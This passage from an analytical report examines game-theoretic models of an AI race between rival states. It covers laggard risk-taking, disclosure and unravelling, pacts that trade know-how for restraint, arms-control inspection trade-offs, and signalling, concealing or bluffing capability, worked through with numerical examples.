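A hostile laggard may also do something more dangerous than stay in the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models states that learn about a technology over time and choose when to deploy it. It cites Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), among others, for the finding that large gaps can discourage laggards, but its own model can produce the opposite effect.

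Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Each state can see its own level and its rival's. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the top level the technology is completely safe, so states have a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by its enmity, *e*, which is always less than 1.

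A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why it might gamble. Suppose Brell is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise it loses anyway.

- At enmity 0.3, waiting costs Brell 0.30 and gambling costs it 0.31, so it waits.
- At enmity 0.6, waiting costs 0.60 and gambling costs 0.52, so it gambles.
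- If the weaker technology had only a 5 percent chance of winning, gambling would cost 0.61 even at enmity 0.6, and Brell would wait.

If Brell catches up, it can achieve the same performance with less risk, because it now understands that version better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore finds that the shared risk falls when a hostile and fairly capable laggard catches up. If the laggard is less hostile or less capable, it holds back while it is behind, and the risk rises when it catches up. The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by taking more risk, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

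These results describe the safest equilibrium whenever there are several, so real states could do worse. The states also always know each other's positions, so we can't use the model to predict how they would behave if they didn't. But the results do suggest that showing a gap to some laggards is more dangerous than showing it to others. A state that is hopelessly behind may give up, while one that is only moderately behind may gamble, especially if it is hostile. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar situation, which they call Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Human behaviour offers some support too, as lagging participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

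The two accounts differ partly because they give the laggard different choices. In the discouragement account, competing is expensive, so dropping out saves money. Stafford and colleagues leave out the cost of research, so a laggard saves nothing by dropping out. They expect that if laggards could drop out, corner-cutting would peak around the point where the race stops being competitive. A leader that is pulling away might therefore face its most dangerous period just before its rival drops out.

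In their model, with enmity at 0.3 and their other settings, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Just above 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. A small safety improvement that takes the risk from just above this level to just below it would make the race more dangerous overall, though larger improvements can still reduce the danger.

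### How far to trust what a state sees

All of these models assume that what a player sees is true. In *Racing to Ruin*, silence is ambiguous, but news that a rival has stopped is always correct. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the lag delays the information without distorting it. None of the models lets a state stage a false stop, hide a second programme or mistake ordinary work for a sprint.

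Mistakes can do a lot of damage when the punishment is permanent. Suppose Arden and Brell always notice real cheating after one period, but there is also a 10 percent chance per period of a false alarm, after which both sprint forever. The value of going slow drops from 15 to about 12. If the chance of a false alarm is above 25 percent, going slow is worth less than the 10 that a state can get by cheating. The states could agree on a milder response, such as sprinting for a few periods and then slowing down again, but this would also reduce the penalty for real cheating.

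Accurate monitoring may also cause trouble. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it would slow a race during development, because a leader that can confirm its rival is far from deploying has no need to rush. The paper argues that monitoring becomes destabilising near the end, which is plausible because a state that sees its rival about to finish has a strong reason to deploy first.

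### Why the results may not carry over to states

The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, though each suggests in a footnote that its results may also apply to the United States and China. The basic logic of the threat doesn't depend on profit. States may even find restraint easier in one respect, because a government that cared about its citizens would have more to lose from a disaster than the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which lose only their profits.

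However, retaliation works only if there is time for it. A firm that falls behind can usually go on competing, whereas a state might fear that its rival will win a permanent advantage. If Arden could win outright after sprinting for two periods, Brell's threat to respond in the third would not deter it. The threat of retaliation may therefore deter a firm from taking market share but fail to deter a state that expects to win permanently.

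States may also be able to hide their progress for longer than firms can. The lag in the model ends because a firm has to deploy its system to make money, and deployment reveals what the system can do. A state could use a powerful AI system secretly, for example to design weapons or break into computers, and never release it. The model also assumes that a system creates no risk until its owner deploys it. If a system could cause a disaster before deployment, secrecy would be more dangerous than the model implies.

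The assumption that stopping is permanent also fits states badly, because a government can restart a programme it has closed. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their ceiling no longer applies if firms can restart. The threat to resume could then help both sides stop earlier, but it could also sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

Finally, the models differ on the effects of rivalry. In the constant-hazard example from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that loses more from its rival's progress needs less transparency to stop, because a long race is worse for it. In the one-shot models, greater enmity never makes states safer and often makes them more reckless. Which result applies to states seems to depend largely on whether they mainly fear a long competition or the other side's victory. If they mainly fear defeat, the one-shot result is probably the better guide, and better monitoring alone may not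 restrain them.

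## When a state gains by sharing information

Unlike the states in the models so far, a real state can choose what to tell other states. Whether it gains by sharing depends on whether it shares its position in the race, its know-how or its safety methods.

### Revealing its position

A state that can prove its capability without any downside may find it hard to stay silent. Suppose Arden's capability is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and Arden benefits from looking strong, perhaps because Brell would then make concessions. If Arden always stayed silent, Brell would assume the average, 3, so Arden would gain by proving a 4 or 5. Once Brell expects this, it takes silence to mean a capability between 1 and 3, or 2 on average, so Arden also gains by proving a 3. Brell then puts a silent Arden at 1.5, and Arden proves a 2. Arden gains nothing by proving a 1, but Brell can now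 infer it from the silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) uses one step of the argument. In its model, a firm applies for a patent, and its rival can object by showing, at no cost, that it has already made the same discovery. If the rival doesn't object, everyone learns that it hasn't made the discovery.

In international politics too, leaders have often found ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much, according to Lindsey (2015) in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*. Lindsey gives the example of Bismarck, who showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations in 1887. When leaders fail to reveal their capabilities, rivals are more likely to misjudge each other and fight. Secret alliances are one source of such misjudgements, according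 to research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub described in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*.

One reason states keep so much secret is that proving a capability may give away know-how. Suppose that giving it away hurts Arden as much as looking 1.2 levels weaker would. Arden still gains by proving it is at level 4 or 5. But at level 3, proof would leave it with the equivalent of 1.8, and it does better by staying silent because Brell already treats a silent Arden as a 2. The unravelling stops there, and Brell can't tell whether a silent Arden is at level 1 or level 3.

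Brell will also infer less from Arden's silence if it thinks Arden may be unable to prove anything. This is a realistic possibility with AI, since a government may not know exactly what its own companies have.

The argument also assumes that Arden wants to look strong. If Brell would respond to a strong Arden by sprinting, or by attacking before the gap grew, Arden would rather look weak. In principle the unravelling could then run the other way, with weak states proving their weakness and rivals taking silence as a sign of strength. But weakness is much harder to prove than strength, because testing one model can't rule out that Arden is hiding a better one.

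A state that stays silent also risks attack. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails when states can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters any large build-up. When a state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up. A state that isn't building anything threatening therefore has a strong reason to prove it, if it can.

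Uncertainty can also help a state in bargaining. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) studied a large class of models in which two states invest in their armed forces, then bargain, and go to war if they fail to agree. Neither state has private information at the start, but each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

To see why, suppose Brell were certain that Arden had armed heavily, and offered it just enough to avoid a war. Arden could have saved its money and received the same offer. But if Brell expected Arden to save its money, it would offer less, and arming would be worthwhile again. So neither state's choice can be fully predictable. This kind of secrecy doesn't protect any know-how, so better methods of proof wouldn't end it.

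### Which states would prefer open knowledge

The 2013 race model suggests another reason for strong states to prefer secrecy. The table shows what Arden can expect in a race with a bitter rival (enmity 1 and µ = 2) when it knows its own capability, but Brell's could be anything from 0 to 2. These figures are calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' equilibrium formulas and are not results that they published.

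| Arden's capability | Expected payoff with private knowledge | Expected payoff with public knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

At capability 2, Arden wins whether knowledge is private or public. It can be completely safe with private knowledge, because a rival close behind doesn't know that it is close, but with public knowledge Arden has to take risks whenever its lead is less than 1. At capability 0.5, Arden wins one race in four under either regime, with an average safety of 0.25 when it wins.

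So among bitter rivals, the strongest state loses most from open knowledge, even though it would start the unravelling. This comparison is between regimes in which both states have the same kind of knowledge. The formulas don't cover what would happen if Arden alone revealed its position.

When rivals are less hostile, with enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, the same calculation shows that every state does better with public knowledge. The strongest possible state's expected payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The weakest possible state gains more, from 0.17 to 0.38, because it cares somewhat about a safe outcome and can expect the winner to be more careful. Such rivals could agree to openness before either knew how the race would go, and neither would regret it after learning its own capability.

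Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, doubt that the danger of openness in the 2013 model applies to AI at present. They argue that the harm comes less from knowing who is ahead than from knowing exactly what a state must do to overtake its rival, and nobody yet knows which steps will lead to transformative AI. Like Emery-Xu and colleagues, they question the assumption that even the slightest lead guarantees victory.

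### Trading know-how for restraint

Stafford and Trager show in a preliminary draft that a leader can sometimes gain by sharing know-how it would normally want to keep from a rival, in exchange for the rival's withdrawal from the most dangerous part of the race.

In one model of an AI race, two states build up knowledge one discovery at a time. Each new discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the race and leaves the winner better off and the loser worse off from then on. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. The states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, so the leader gains twice as much from a discovery it keeps to itself.

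Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, which keeps the gap constant. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader can pursue transformative AI without competition. Since only one state is experimenting, the expected harm from accidents also falls by half. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to what they would have done without it, which may be an all-out race.

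Whether the pact holds depends on the size of the gap. In one of the examples, the loser of the race loses four times as much as the winner gains:

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking.
- If it is two discoveries behind, both states keep to the pact.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it would probably win anyway.

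Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough that the laggard continues its research however far behind it falls. If those advances are worth less, any large enough gap prevents a race, because either the laggard gives up on its own or the leader shares to avoid the accidents the laggard would cause. If they are worth too much, no gap allows a pact.

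The Goldilocks pact requires high stakes. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's loss to the size of the winner's gain, the laggard accepts the pact however large the gap, but the leader never offers it. A race no longer threatens the leader enough to justify giving up its exclusive discoveries.

Instead of sharing discoveries, the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the gap would then grow with each discovery, until the laggard was too far behind to be a threat and the leader had no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the pact. Sharing can work where payment fails if discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off, while in other cases only payment works.

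The pact doesn't always need good monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if the laggard causes an accident or starts using what it has learned. Cheating can still leave the laggard worse off if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents do enough harm. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one at regular intervals. This works in some conditions, but a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating. Stafford and Trager don't test a pact in which neither state can see the other's research, though that may be closer to the real problem.

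Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had first negotiated only a ban on spreading weapons, and added the promise after other countries objected. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango rejects the view that the treaty was a bargain. They also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help have been more likely to seek weapons, though signing the treaty seems to make this less likely.

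The treaty is a fairly weak precedent for a deal between great powers over AI. The nuclear powers already had the bomb, and some of the countries that gave it up had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. A laggard in AI would have to let its rival be first to a technology whose effects nobody can predict, and nothing in the pact limits what the leader may do afterwards. The states would also need a good estimate of the gap between them. A gap of two discoveries in the model doesn't correspond to any number of months, so it is hard to say whether the gap between the United States and China is in the right range.

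### When the prize makes firms keep secrets

Kim and Poggi find that higher stakes can discourage sharing. In their model, two firms race to develop a product, and each can either use an old method or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can keep it secret, or it can patent the method and sell its rival a licence, after which both firms use it.

Secrecy helps the first firm because its rival may keep searching for something the firm has already found. If the rival knew about the discovery, it might abandon the search and work on the product with the old method. It would then have a better chance of winning, and so a stronger position in negotiating a licence fee.

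Suppose developing the product takes 12 months on average with the old method, while the faster method takes five months to find and another three to use. The rival may find the faster method independently and claim the right to use it despite the patent. If such claims always succeed, Kim and Poggi's formulas imply that firms reliably share the discovery only when the prize is less than about 12 times the cost of a year's work. For larger prizes, they keep at least some discoveries secret. If the patent holds against such claims at least one time in nine, firms can share however large the prize is.

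No court will enforce a great power's patent against its rival, so states are closer to the version of the model without patents, in which firms share nothing. Kim and Poggi regard this secrecy as a loss because it slows innovation. But their model doesn't include the possibility of disaster, and in a dangerous race some delay might be welcome.

The two models differ on how the stakes affect sharing because the leader gets something different in return for its know-how. A rival that pays a licence fee stays in the race, so a bigger prize makes the secret more valuable relative to the fee. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the rival stops its research, which is worth more to the leader when being overtaken would mean a bigger loss. A state racing for a very large prize therefore has little reason to share know-how unless its rival credibly commits to restraint in exchange.

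### Sharing safety methods

Safety methods are easier to share because the leader may benefit directly when a rival uses them. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this case to show that a leader can gain by sharing technology unilaterally.

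How much a state gains by sharing information depends on enmity. Suppose Arden has a 70 percent chance of winning an AI race and, if it won, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Brell's risk of causing a disaster if it won would be 50 percent, but Arden has a method that would cut that to 20 percent. At enmity 0.5, sharing the method raises Arden's expected payoff from 0.705 to 0.75 if each state's chance of winning stays the same. If the method also makes Brell faster, Arden still gains as long as Brell's chance of winning, initially 30 percent, stays below 39 percent.

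At enmity 1, Arden gains nothing by sharing a safety method, even one that has no effect on speed, because it considers Brell's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Sharing would make sense only if Arden thought a disaster worse than defeat, or if Brell could cause one without winning. Both seem plausible for AI, so the basic race model probably understates the case for bitter rivals to share safety methods.

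Sharing safety methods may help a rival, because many of them also improve capability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can make it both safer and more capable. Even research that only measures what models can do may help a rival. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers try to get the best possible performance out of it, and their techniques can be useful elsewhere. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" improved models' performance on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products.

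Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals could work together. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance capabilities generally, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Risks of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | May expose details of chips and data centres; a rival could build in a hidden way to cheat |
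| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States may promote standards that favour themselves |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival could use it to develop more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | May reveal security secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas than infrastructure and evaluations, but each area varies widely. Rivals could test whether models produce false or biased content without revealing much, while designing a verification device for chips might require detailed knowledge of each other's hardware.

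Their study examines the risks of cooperation and doesn't try to measure the benefits. This matters because some topics may be easy to discuss because they involve so little new information. Protocols that contain only what everybody already knows pose few risks, but for the same reason they might not make a reckless developer much safer. Methods that could prevent a disaster may be harder to separate from the design of the most advanced systems.

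Even a method that affects only safety could change how a rival behaves. Stafford and colleagues found that a small reduction in risk can lead a cautious laggard to deploy its technology earlier. Before sharing a method, a leader would therefore want to consider how the recipient will respond to the lower risk, as well as whether the method works.

### Opening up to inspection

Agreements to slow down or limit AI require another kind of disclosure, since each state must be able to check that the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is difficult partly because inspectors who see enough of a state's territory to rule out secret cheating may also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race.

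Suppose Arden inspects Brell under an agreement worth 5 to Arden. Compared with complying, Brell gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 5 if Arden catches it. To deter Brell, Arden must detect cheating at least 67 percent of the time. But Arden also learns from the inspections where Brell is vulnerable.

Suppose inspections that catch all cheating would let Arden gain 6 by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it had learned, and that this gain is proportional to the detection rate. Brell is then safe as long as the detection rate is no more than 83 percent, and any rate between 67 and 83 percent will support the agreement. If perfect inspections would let Arden gain 10, Brell is safe only up to 50 percent. That is below the 67 percent minimum, so no level of inspection can satisfy both states.

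Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency and security requirements. In their model, however tempting it is to cheat, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military use. The trade-off between the two is worse for things that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is also worse when a state keeps other secrets in the same place.

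Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries.

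They find the same trade-off in the years between the world wars, when Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which countries could count through espionage without admitting inspectors. These cases show that a state with nothing illegal to hide may still refuse to be open, but we can't tell from them how often the trade-off, rather than some other obstacle, has prevented an agreement.

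AI seems to fall between missile silos, which are easy to identify, and biotechnology, where the same equipment might make beer, vaccines or weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the comparison of silos with biotechnology in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. A large AI data centre is easy to find because it needs a lot of power and cooling. But the same chips may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and an inspector who checks a training run could learn how a company organises its most valuable work.

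Some proposals try to solve the problem by limiting what the inspector can learn. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, allowed only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. AI chips could produce cryptographic records of how a developer had used them, so an inspector could confirm the amount of computing without seeing the model or its training data. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical procedure for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company might also use one to show that a training run stayed below an agreed limit.

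These methods could make the trade-off much milder, but they are at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state might hide a backdoor in a jointly developed system and then fake its compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and offering large rewards to people who find flaws. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what the other side has collected and kept. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced the information leaked in six limited verification tasks, but it is unknown whether this would work against a determined state.

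Individually harmless answers can also be sensitive when taken together. Regular reports of chip use could reveal the pace of a company's experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Better AI would make such inferences easier, so a state deciding whether to release data has to consider what its rival's future systems might extract from it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that new technology doesn't necessarily help arms control, because improved monitoring can also improve espionage.

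A technical method also cannot settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections. With AI, opponents of an agreement could always point to another way of cheating, such as spreading a training run across several countries or getting better results from less computing power.

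Daley starts with a modest agreement, in which the United States and China would tell each other about large training runs but could still carry them out. He thinks this is plausible if both countries fear surprise and neither expects a small lead to last. If the leader expects its advantage to become permanent, it has no reason to warn its rival, even if verification reveals nothing else.

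## When a state gains by demonstrating, hiding or exaggerating its capability

A state that cannot prove its strength can still claim it, but its rival has little reason to believe the claim. If announcing a powerful AI system won concessions, strong and weak states alike would announce one. Game theorists call such statements, which require no sacrifice to make, cheap talk. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that the incentive to misrepresent strength or resolve is a central reason states fight when both would prefer a deal. Branislav Slantchev (2014) notes in lectures on crisis bargaining that strong states suffer from this too, because they can't set themselves apart from weak ones.

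### What makes a display credible

A signal is credible if a weak state is unwilling or unable to mimic it. Suppose Brell would make concessions worth 10 to Arden if it believed Arden was strong. Arden can stage a test in front of foreign observers. The test costs Arden 4 if it has a working system, but without one, Arden would have to spend 14 to rig a convincing test.

- A strong Arden gains 6 by testing.
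- A weak Arden would lose 4, so it doesn't test.

Brell can therefore believe the test. If rigging cost only 8, a weak Arden would gain 2 by doing it, and the test would prove nothing. The same would be true if rigging still cost 14 but the concessions were worth 20. A display that convinces a rival in a small dispute may therefore fail to do so when much more is at stake.

The test is a sunk cost, which a state incurs up front whatever happens later. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasts this with tying hands, where a leader creates a penalty, such as the anger of voters, that applies only if it fails to follow through. Suppose Arden promises to hold the test next month and Brell concedes now. If Arden would lose 12 in standing by breaking the promise, a weak Arden would end up at −2, so it shouldn't promise. If it would lose only 5, a weak Arden would still gain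 by promising, so the promise is as worthless as any other claim.

In equilibrium, leaders in Fearon's games never bluff with either kind of signal, but he was modelling a state's interests, which nobody can observe. Capability is different because a weak state may be unable to stage the display, however much it spends. The display can then convince other states even if a strong state can stage it easily. Montgomery (2019), in *Signals of strength*, argues that military strength is itself hard to gauge, so a state may need demonstrations to deter enemies and reassure allies. Most earlier work had treated displays as a way to gain prestige or communicate resolve.

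*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, was an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI. It uses four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building large facilities for testing |
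| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now, though later actions can win some of it back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

These examples mostly show how careful a developer intends to be and give little evidence of how capable it is. The study also looks at companies. Anthropic, for example, delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had a similar product out. It lost business but showed that it was willing to avoid a rush. CSET warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may weigh the costs differently from governments.

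### Revealing or concealing

Another drawback of a convincing display is that the rival can prepare for what it has seen. A tank still works when the enemy knows about it, but some capabilities depend on secrecy, as *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains. If the United States can disable North Korean missiles by exploiting a flaw in them, North Korea could fix the flaw once it understood the method. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they developed countermeasures, and the Americans took years to recover some of the ability.

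A secret capability can't deter anyone, and a state that announces one without demonstrating it may not be believed. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long find that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when it is unclear whether the rival could counter it.

Suppose a secret capability would be worth 30 to Arden in a war, and the chance of war is 10 percent. Keeping it secret is then worth 3. Revealing it brings a political gain of 2, but Brell may find a counter before any war starts.

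- If Brell has a 50 percent chance of finding one, revealing is worth 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so Arden reveals.
- If Brell has a 90 percent chance, revealing is worth 2 + 0.3 = 2.3, so Arden conceals.
- If Brell has a 90 percent chance but Arden has a substitute half as good, revealing is worth 3.65, so Arden reveals.

The example leaves out the possibility that revealing the capability would make war less likely, which would strengthen the case for doing so.

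Green and Long give a real case at each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily, and the United States didn't signal that it had the programme. In 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept low-level voice messages wasn't unique, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive change to its procedures.

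A state can sometimes show what a system does and hide how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. French intelligence had obtained a dossier on what the KGB was trying to learn about Western technology, and the Americans allegedly used it to feed the Soviets misleading details. The Soviets learned that stealth was real, but in 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter it. Some of this account rests on the claims of a man who helped run the deception, and nobody can show how much the deception added to deterrence.

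Thomas Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* suggests that a state can also provoke competitors into spending on defences against a capability they only half understand. An article in War on the Rocks lists the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successful uses of this approach against the Soviet Union. In an AI race, this tactic would be dangerous if the rival responded by building a more powerful AI instead of a defence.

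Secrecy also has practical drawbacks. In a review of Green and Long's study, James Holmes (2020) of the Naval War College points out that forces can't practise properly with a weapon they must keep entirely hidden, so it may fail when they need it. Green and Long add that few officials know about all of a government's secret programmes. Even in classified war games, players may be told only to trust that a capability exists. Such a government may also be bad at deciding when to reveal a capability. A CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) warns that, without reforms to American planning, revealing a disruptive capability in a crisis will have little effect or unintended consequences.

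### Releasing advances in parcels

A leading state can also choose when to reveal each advance. Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore model a naval leader that releases its innovations in batches to pre-empt its rivals, a strategy they call plunging. In a 2017 article, *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'*, Blanken argues that the United States could hold back dangerous rivals by slowing its military research. The title refers to HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship launched in 1906 that made every existing battleship look out of date.

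A simple example shows why releasing advances in parcels can work. Suppose a new fleet costs Brell 4 to build. The fleet will be worth 10 if it matches Arden's when it is finished, but only 1 if Arden has brought out something better by then. Brell should build only if it thinks the chance of Arden doing so is below two in three. By keeping an advance in reserve, Arden can make Brell's investment look unwise. If Arden released everything at once, Brell could study all of it and Arden would have nothing left to respond with.

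This suggests that the technology that rivals can see will advance in jumps, and more slowly than the leader could manage, because a secure leader has little reason to release its next advance until someone threatens to catch up. If the leader postpones the research, as Blanken recommends, the actual frontier slows too. If it finishes the research but keeps the results secret, only the public frontier slows, and the leader's hidden lead over it grows.

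Plunging requires a comfortable lead. If Brell might make the same discovery next month, Arden risks being overtaken while it waits. Each jump also reduces the value of what the leader already has. *Dreadnought* made Britain's own older battleships obsolete, so rivals had less of a lead to overcome. An AI leader would probably lose less because it can replace old models quickly. But every model it releases gives rivals something to distil, which is much easier than copying a battleship was.

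### Looking weak on purpose

Sometimes a strong state does better by appearing weak. In Slantchev's model from *Feigning Weakness* (2010), a strong state in a crisis wants its opponent to know its strength so that it gets a better deal, but it also wants the advantage of surprise if war comes.

For example, suppose Arden is strong. Brell would offer a deal worth 6 if it knew this, but only 2 if it thought Arden was weak. War would be worth 4 to Arden if Brell was prepared and 7 if Brell was surprised. Arden does best to hide its strength, reject the poor offer and attack. If a surprise war were worth only 5, Arden would do better to show its strength and take the deal.

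Slantchev's motivating case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. The United States consulted its allies, flew reconnaissance missions, read the Chinese press and concluded that China would not intervene. According to Slantchev's slides on the case, the United States estimated in late November that there were no more than 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in Korea, when there were over 300,000. China gained a large battlefield advantage, but it couldn't deter the American advance with troops the Americans didn't know about.

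In a technology race, a state that looked weak would benefit because its rival would take its time, and the state could then surprise it with a finished system. An AI developer can easily look weak by not releasing its best model or by making a model do badly on tests. A rival that wrongly thinks it has a large lead may also take more care, as real leaders do in the race models.

Hiding strength backfires if the rival was close to giving up, since it may then stay in the race because the leader looks beatable. It also backfires if the strong state needed concessions, which it cannot win with strength that nobody has seen. And if Brell catches Arden hiding a system once, it may assume from then on that Arden always has another. Brell would then give less weight to honest evidence that Arden had slowed down, which could make an agreement on restraint harder to reach.

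### Bluffing strength

A weak state might prefer to look so strong that its rival gives up. Suppose again that staying in the race costs Brell 0.15 and a win is worth 1. This time, Brell's chance of winning is one in three against a weak Arden and one in 20 against a strong one. Brell will drop out if it is at least 65 percent sure that Arden is strong.

Brell initially thinks Arden is equally likely to be strong or weak. If every weak state would claim to be strong, Brell learns nothing from Arden's claim and stays in the race. If only half of weak states would make the claim, hearing it raises Brell's confidence that Arden is strong to 67 percent, and Brell drops out. A bluff can therefore succeed only if most claims of strength are true, so something, such as the risk of being caught, must deter many weak states from bluffing.

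A state can give a false impression without lying. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked more impressive than American ones because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae in plain view on deck, while American ships carried better missiles inside their hulls. Holmes is similarly unsure whether China's newer destroyers, which look like their American counterparts, also perform like them.

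Exaggeration can also have domestic causes. *On optimism about new military technologies* describes how competition between the American armed services and programme managers' desire for resources lead to overoptimistic forecasts, and it finds similar patterns in how defence entrepreneurs present AI. These forecasts are meant for budget committees or investors, but a rival state can also read them and may not realise that the speaker was trying to raise money.

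Bluffing backfires when the rival believes the claim and works harder, as the United States did when it feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. The bluffer then faces a faster rival but lacks the strength it claimed. In an AI race, the rival could also attack the bluffer to stop a system that doesn't exist.

### What an AI demonstration proves

Demonstrations of AI differ both in how convincing they are and in how much they help the rival.

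| Demonstration | What a rival can conclude | What may mislead it | Know-how it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score announced by the developer | Little, unless outsiders can repeat the test | The developer chose the test, or the model saw the questions in training | Almost none |
| Model available as an online service | The developer has at least this much capability | It may have a better model in reserve | Answers that the rival can use for distillation |
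| Model with published weights | The same, and the rival can test it in private | It may have a better model in reserve | The model itself |
| Cyber operation | The attacker could break into this target | Human hackers may have done most of the work | The flaws it used and any tools left behind |

A state can easily announce a test score, so others have reason to doubt it. A public AI service is harder to fake because millions of people can give it tasks that the developer didn't choose. Publishing the model's weights adds little further proof of strength and gives away far more. A state that only wants others to believe in its capability would usually do better to offer a service, or to let an independent evaluator test the model without being able to copy it. This would resemble the American approach to stealth aircraft, which was to show what they could do while keeping secret how they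 did it.

A cyber operation is the most dramatic display in the table, but it proves less about AI than it seems to. The victim can see that it was breached but may not know who did it or whether an AI model found the way in. An attacker that wants to prove its AI capability has to claim the operation and explain part of it. Another article in War on the Rocks notes that military operations normally limit disclosure to preserve capabilities for later missions, whereas signalling needs a controlled message.

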